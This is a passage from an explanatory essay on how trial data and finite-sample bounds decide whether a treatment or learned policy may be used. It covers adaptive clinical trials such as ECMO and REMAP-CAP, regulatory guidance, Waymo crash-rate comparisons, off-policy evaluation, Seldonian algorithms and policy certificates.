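The first baby received ECMO and survived, and the second received conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and the next eight draws were all for ECMO. All eight babies survived, which ended the randomisation, and two more babies then received ECMO and survived. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived and the one baby on conventional treatment died.

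The randomised comparison alone is much weaker evidence than Bartlett and colleagues suggested when they wrote that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". If the treatment made no difference and one of the 12 babies was going to die, the chance that this baby would be the only control is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent, even without allowing for the adaptive rule.

Their stronger argument relies on other patients. By the end of 1984, 19 babies who met the criteria had received ECMO and all had survived, which puts the survival rate above 78.5 percent with 99 percent confidence. Before the hospital used ECMO, more than 90 percent of babies who met the criteria had died. But this compares babies from different periods, which randomisation is meant to avoid. Readers who doubt the earlier death rate learn very little from the randomised trial's one control patient, and the trial is hardly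 needed if that rate is trusted.

The starting urn made such an extreme result more likely. If every baby on ECMO survives and every other baby dies, the urn assigns an average of two of the first ten patients to the control group, with a 36 percent chance of assigning at most one. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the average is 3.1 and the chance of at most one is 13 percent. Under the same assumption, about one more baby would have died on average with three pairs.

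The trial also shows the risk of adapting to an early result. Bartlett and colleagues counted babies as survivors once they left hospital, but three of the 11 later died. Two died from conditions present at birth, and the third had severe brain damage after a haemorrhage during ECMO.

Two later trials had more control patients. The first, in Boston in the late 1980s, randomised babies equally until four had died on one treatment, then gave everyone the other. Four of ten babies died on conventional treatment and none of nine died on ECMO. Of the next 20 babies, who all received ECMO, one died. Because doctors still disagreed about the evidence, British researchers ran the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), which judged treatments by survival to age one without severe disability. The trial allocated 185 babies about equally and stopped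 early when the advantage of ECMO was clear. Of 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care.

Bartlett and colleagues were therefore right that ECMO saves lives. But 40 to 60 percent of the control babies in the later trials died, far fewer than the 90 percent in Michigan's earlier records. The entry criteria differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they support the doubts about relying on past death rates. Gathering the stronger evidence also meant that more babies died. If the British control babies had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO, about 24 fewer would have died.

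According to *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, the Michigan trial's extreme imbalance and disputed interpretation help explain why so few response-adaptive trials followed.

### What regulators accept

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for drug regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline for trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. It accepts adaptive designs if researchers specify the possible changes before the trial starts, justify them, control the false-positive rate and keep interim results confidential. Until ICH agrees on a final version, regional guidance remains valid, including the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs.

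The ICH draft allows randomised allocation that responds to results, but lists several problems with it. The most serious arises when the patients or their care change over time. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and each cures 40 percent of those who receive it among the first 200 patients and 60 percent among the next 200, who are less ill. If the trial splits the first 200 equally but gives the new treatment to 160 of the next 200, the new treatment has an overall success rate of 52 percent and the old one 46 percent. Equal allocation throughout would give 50 percent for both.

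Researchers can avoid this by comparing patients only with others from the same period. ICH suggests changing the allocation at only one or a few interim analyses, then combining the results from each stage with weights fixed in advance. It warns that some other corrections may give the trial less power than equal allocation would.

ICH discourages deterministic rules, such as repeating a treatment after each success and switching after each failure, because staff can predict the next assignment. The plain Gittins rule has the same problem, however much it may benefit patients.

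Stopping early is much less controversial. In a group sequential trial, researchers keep the allocation fixed but analyse the data at planned times and stop if the evidence is already convincing. ICH says early stopping may add minimal uncertainty if researchers plan it carefully. Stopping early limits the number of patients on the weaker treatment without making one group very small. But trials tend to stop early when the results look unusually good, so the estimated benefit is likely to be too high.

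Drug companies object to some of these demands. In *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, Eglovitch (2026) reports their complaint that adaptive designs appear to take more effort to justify than conventional ones.

The standard of proof is also changing. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) describes an FDA draft from June 2026 that gives more scope for approval based on one trial with supporting evidence, instead of two trials. It also discusses being flexible about results that miss the usual one-sided threshold of 0.025. If regulators accepted a threshold of 0.05, our fixed trial would need about 303 patients per group instead of 385. Fewer patients would get the weaker treatment during the trial, but a treatment with no effect would be twice as likely to pass.

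### Stopping rules in a large adaptive trial

REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, used both adaptive allocation and early stopping during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its statisticians regularly updated the probability that each treatment was better than the control. They declared a treatment effective if this probability rose above 99 percent, and futile if the treatment had less than a 5 percent chance of improving the odds of a better outcome by more than 20 percent.

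The arthritis drug tocilizumab passed the first threshold in November 2020. In the results published in 2021, 28 percent of the 353 patients on the drug died in hospital, compared with 36 percent of the 402 in the control group. Since the control group was still larger, stopping early probably helped patients more than any shift in allocation.

A threshold of 99 percent doesn't imply a false-positive rate of 1 percent, because each new analysis is another chance to cross it by luck. Planners can estimate the true rate by simulating many trials of a treatment that has no effect.

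### How many patients will follow

Whether to favour learning or the patients in the trial depends largely on how many people will need the treatment afterwards. Suppose a trial gives each of our two treatments to n patients, and all later patients get whichever did better, even if the difference is not statistically significant. The table gives the expected number of cures lost during and after the trial.

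| Patients per group | 1,000 patients in total | 1 million patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 7,700 |
| 385 | 39 | 290 |
| 690 | Not possible | 78 |

With 1,000 patients, the best trial size is about 100 per group. A conventional trial would lose more than twice as many cures, because it would enroll most of the patients and leave only 230 to benefit from the result. With a million patients, the best size is about 690 per group, and a trial of 100 per group would lose far more cures. These sizes assume that the planner knows the gap is 0.1.

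An adaptive rule can depend on the number of remaining patients. The Whittle index is a version of the Gittins index for a trial of fixed length. With 80 patients left, the index is higher for a treatment that has cured one of three patients than for one that has cured five of ten, but with 40 left it is slightly higher for the second. For the last patient, it equals the estimated success rate, because no later patient could benefit from learning more.

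Adding up cures in this way assumes that a cure after the trial can make up for one lost during it, which not everyone accepts. A doctor may feel bound to give each patient the treatment that currently looks best, however many others would benefit from learning more about the alternatives. But Villar and colleagues quote the statistician Don Berry, who says it is controversial for a trial even to include treating its own patients among its goals.

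The case for putting a trial's patients first is strongest for rare diseases, because those patients may be a large share of everyone with the condition. Villar and colleagues simulated such a trial with 80 patients and four treatments, whose success rates were 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Equal allocation averaged 36 successes, with a power of 30 percent. The Whittle index averaged nearly 43 successes, but its power was 10 percent. The controlled Gittins rule averaged 38 successes, with a power of 35 percent. If few patients will come after these 80, the Whittle index is the best of the three, since the other two would probably also fail to show that a treatment works.

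## Deciding from data whether a learned policy may be used

An operator can use a finite-sample bound to decide whether a learned policy may be used, much as regulators use trial results to decide whether doctors may use a treatment. The operator sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum value and uses the policy only if the data show, with a chosen confidence, that it meets the standard. This test takes far less data than the bounds for UBEV or MERL suggest, because it evaluates one fixed policy, regardless of how the learner found it.

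### Trials without a failure

Suppose a policy fails in each independent trial with probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were ln(1/δ)/n or more, this chance would be at most δ. After n trials without a failure, the operator can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

p < ln(1/δ) / n

If a treatment has caused no fatal reactions in n patients, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its fatality rate is about 3/n. The limit is about 1 percent after 300 patients without a fatal reaction, and about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. Bartlett and colleagues applied an exact version of this rule to their 19 ECMO survivors.

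The rule rejects many good policies. A policy whose true failure rate is half the permitted maximum has only a 22 percent chance of completing a test at 95 percent confidence without a failure. If its failure rate is a tenth of the maximum, the chance is 74 percent.

The test can also do harm, because even if the operator stops at the first failure, that failure may kill someone.

### How far a driverless fleet has to drive

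Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the rule to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, it would have to drive

ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

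Estimating a fatality rate of this size precisely takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths, which corresponds to 8.8 billion miles. Under their formula, comparing a fleet with human drivers would take about 5 billion miles if the fleet's true rate is 20 percent lower, and the fleet would still have only about an even chance of passing. They conclude that developers can't show by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars are safe with respect to deaths.

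Driverless taxis have since driven almost the first of these distances, but with paying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals based on those counts, and they treat the human rates as known.

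| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

All three outcomes are common enough to test for the whole fleet, but deaths alone are too rare. Waymo does not report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even with no deaths the fleet would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorcycles, lorries and motorways.

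Results for single cities are less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 in the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of no such crashes over that distance. By the zero-failure rule, the true rate could still be nearly 60 percent above the human rate. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, a count of zero is strong evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

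An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, so the 95 percent interval for the reduction is roughly 60 to 76 percent if we again treat the human rate as known.

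According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the IIHS study found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The study also found a reduction of only 35 percent in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. These figures don't contradict each other, because the studies cover different outcomes and periods. But an operator has to choose the outcome before the test so that it can't pick the most favorable one afterward.

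Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes and raises the human benchmark rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The adjustment is reasonable, but the confidence interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in it.

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than the overall driving population. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with drivers of the newest cars.

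No one can run this test on a company that keeps its mileage secret. ConsumerAffairs reports that only Waymo voluntarily gave IIHS its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. But a fleet could have the same mix as human drivers and ten times as many crashes, so the mix alone can't determine whether a policy may be used.

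### Testing a new policy on old records

Before anyone tries a new policy, an operator may be able to estimate its value from decisions made under the old one. The usual method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a patient's record is the product, over all decisions in it, of

probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

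Suppose a hospital has been choosing between our two treatments by coin toss, and a new policy would give the better one to 90 percent of patients. Each patient who received the better treatment gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each of the others gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the weighted average result is

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.59

on average, which is the new policy's true success rate. The old policy's rate is 0.55.

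*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns such an estimate into a lower confidence bound. The simplest bound uses Hoeffding's inequality. The weighted results lie between 0 and 1.8, so with n patients the 95 percent lower bound is their average minus 1.8 × √(ln(20)/(2n)). With about 3,000 patients, this bound averages 0.55 and has about an even chance of exceeding the old policy's value. With 12,000 patients, it averages 0.57 and nearly always exceeds that value.

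Long sequences of decisions are much harder to evaluate because the weights multiply. After ten such decisions, the largest weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Detecting the same difference of 0.04 using Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 119 million patients.

Thomas and colleagues reduce this requirement by cutting off very large weighted results. Since no result is below zero, cutting off the large ones can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average also holds for the original. They tested this on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. From 100,000 recorded attempts, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, and their method gave 0.145.

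Their companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), turns the bound into a decision rule. The algorithm uses part of the data to pick a candidate policy and the rest to test it. The candidate replaces the old policy only if the lower bound from the test data is above the old policy's value. The split is necessary because a search through many candidates tends to find one that scored well by luck. If an operator tests 20 candidates, each on independent data, and none is better than the old policy but each has a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass 64 percent of the time.

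Medical records often contain too few relevant patients for such a test. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. They measured how many patients effectively contribute to an estimate. A common formula for this effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

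The effective sample size for evaluating a new policy can be a small fraction of the number of patients in the records. Suppose the policy always recommends one particular dose, and doctors chose that dose 80 percent of the time at each of 18 decisions. Only 1.8 percent of patients received the recommended dose every time, so records of 4,000 patients give an effective sample of about 72 patients. If the doctors had chosen that dose half the time, probably no patient would have received it at every decision.

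A policy that differs greatly from current practice is therefore the hardest to test, although it may offer the largest improvement. Researchers must also estimate the doctors' probabilities from the records. If doctors gave stronger drugs to patients who looked sicker in ways that nobody recorded, the weights will be wrong, and the confidence interval can be narrow despite the error.

### Algorithms that can return no solution

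Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) extended this approach in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, which introduced the Seldonian framework. The user defines the undesirable behaviours and a permitted failure probability for each. The algorithm may return a solution only if a test on separate data shows, with the required confidence, that it avoids those behaviours. If no candidate passes, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

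One experiment used the records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exam scores. Standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference in average error within a set limit and lost only a little accuracy.

In another experiment, the Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard method that penalised low blood sugar in the reward often returned settings that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm returned such settings no more than the permitted 5 percent of the time, and returned no new settings when it had too little data.

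The insulin experiment supports using a separate constraint, because a penalty in the reward lets the learner accept more low blood sugar in exchange for better results elsewhere. But the experiment took place in a simulator, and the constraint limited low blood sugar only on average, so a policy that rarely caused a fatal episode could still have passed the test. Some of the algorithms use approximate confidence intervals so that they need less data. Thomas and colleagues call these algorithms "quasi-Seldonian", because their guarantees depend on how accurate the approximation is.

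### A certificate before each episode

A learner that keeps changing its policy needs a new test after each change. A Uniform-PAC bound limits the number of bad episodes but doesn't identify them. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes learners that identify them in advance. Before each episode, the learner outputs its policy and a number called a certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the learner's policy and the best policy is no larger than the certificate in every episode.

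The learner calculates the certificate by subtracting a lower bound on its policy's value from an upper bound on the best achievable value. For our two treatments, suppose the learner has given each to 4,330 patients and observed success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. UBEV's intervals then extend 0.05 above and below each observed rate. The best achievable rate is at most 0.65 and the better treatment's rate is at least 0.55, so the certificate is 0.1, even though the true gap is zero.

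Dann and colleagues prove that the certificates shrink, so a learner can't satisfy the guarantee by always reporting the largest possible gap. A hospital could let the learner act when the certificate is below a chosen limit and call a doctor when it is not. But if the doctor takes over, the learner may not get the data it needs to lower the certificate.

In a simulation of 4 million episodes, Dann and colleagues changed the mix of cases halfway through. The certificates rose when unfamiliar cases appeared and fell as the learner gained experience. This is useful protection against a change in who arrives for treatment, but not against a change in how the same patients respond, because the learner would still rely on its old data.

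A small certificate also doesn't mean that a policy is safe. If one patient in ten dies under the best available policy, a learner that follows that policy still has a gap of zero. The operator can use the lower bound on the policy's value as a separate test, but that value, like the gap, is an average over patients.

### How a valid test can give the wrong answer

All these tests assume that future cases resemble the ones in the data. If only 1 percent of a fleet's trials were in snow, the zero-failure limit for snow is 100 times as high as the overall limit. Waymo's comparison includes no motorways and no cities that get much snow, so it gives no bound for either. Conditions differ even among the cities it includes. Human drivers have nearly four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

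The trials may also depend on one another. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day for 100 days without a failure. If the trips are independent, the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. But if failures come from a fault that affects every trip on the same day, the operator has only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100. Cars that run the same software are especially likely to fail together.

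Testing repeatedly as data accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm. With normally distributed results, running a 5 percent test at five equally spaced times gives about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and ten looks give about 19 percent. One remedy is to give the kth look a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), because these probabilities add up to at most δ. With this correction, the zero-failure limit at the tenth look for δ = 0.05 is 7.7/n instead of 3/n.

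Researchers have compared Waymo with human drivers many times, including at 7.1 million miles and, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), at 56.7 million. Repeated comparisons can't explain the overall result for serious injuries, because a fleet with the human crash rate would have less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of three or fewer such crashes when 58 were expected. Repeated comparisons matter more for a new city where the difference from human drivers is barely significant.

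After a software update, it is unclear which earlier data still count. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because separate comparisons would have less statistical power. The previous edition of its data, which runs through March 2026, implies about 50 expected crashes with serious injuries and three observed. The next three months added 50.7 million miles and about eight expected crashes of this kind, but apparently no observed crashes that police reports had confirmed as serious.

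If a faulty update had instead made the cars as dangerous as human drivers for those three months, the total would have been about 11 crashes rather than 3, and the combined figure would still have shown an 81 percent reduction. A pooled record is therefore weak evidence about the latest release, even when it is good evidence of the programme's past effect.

But if every update resets the count, the operator may never collect enough data to test rare outcomes. At the rate of those three months, a fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and its software would have to stay unchanged throughout. Waymo instead judges each release before deployment with a "safety case", a structured argument supported by several kinds of tests, and later uses the crash data to check that process.

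Resetting the count can also make the test too lenient. Suppose a developer issues an update after every failure, restarts the count from zero and reports only the run that passes. If the updates change nothing and the true failure rate is exactly at the limit, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is 51 percent. An operator therefore also needs the record of failed attempts.

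### Why a limit theorem can't serve as a gate

An operator cannot use data to check a guarantee of asymptotic optimality, because the guarantee sets no time by which errors must stop. Even a learner that has made no errors so far may be about to start exploring. The guarantee may be a reason to prefer one learning algorithm to another, but the operator still needs a test of the resulting policy that can be completed with a finite amount of data.

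Approximate confidence intervals can introduce the same problem into a test that appears to be valid for finite samples. The normal approximation relies on a theorem about large samples. After trials with no failures, it gives a standard error of zero and therefore an upper limit of zero, whether there were ten trials or ten million. For Waymo's three crashes with serious injuries, it gives an interval from −0.4 to 6.4, while the exact method gives 0.6 to 8.8. Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures. An operator worried about rare disasters will usually have far fewer failures than that, and needs an exact interval or a finite-sample inequality instead.
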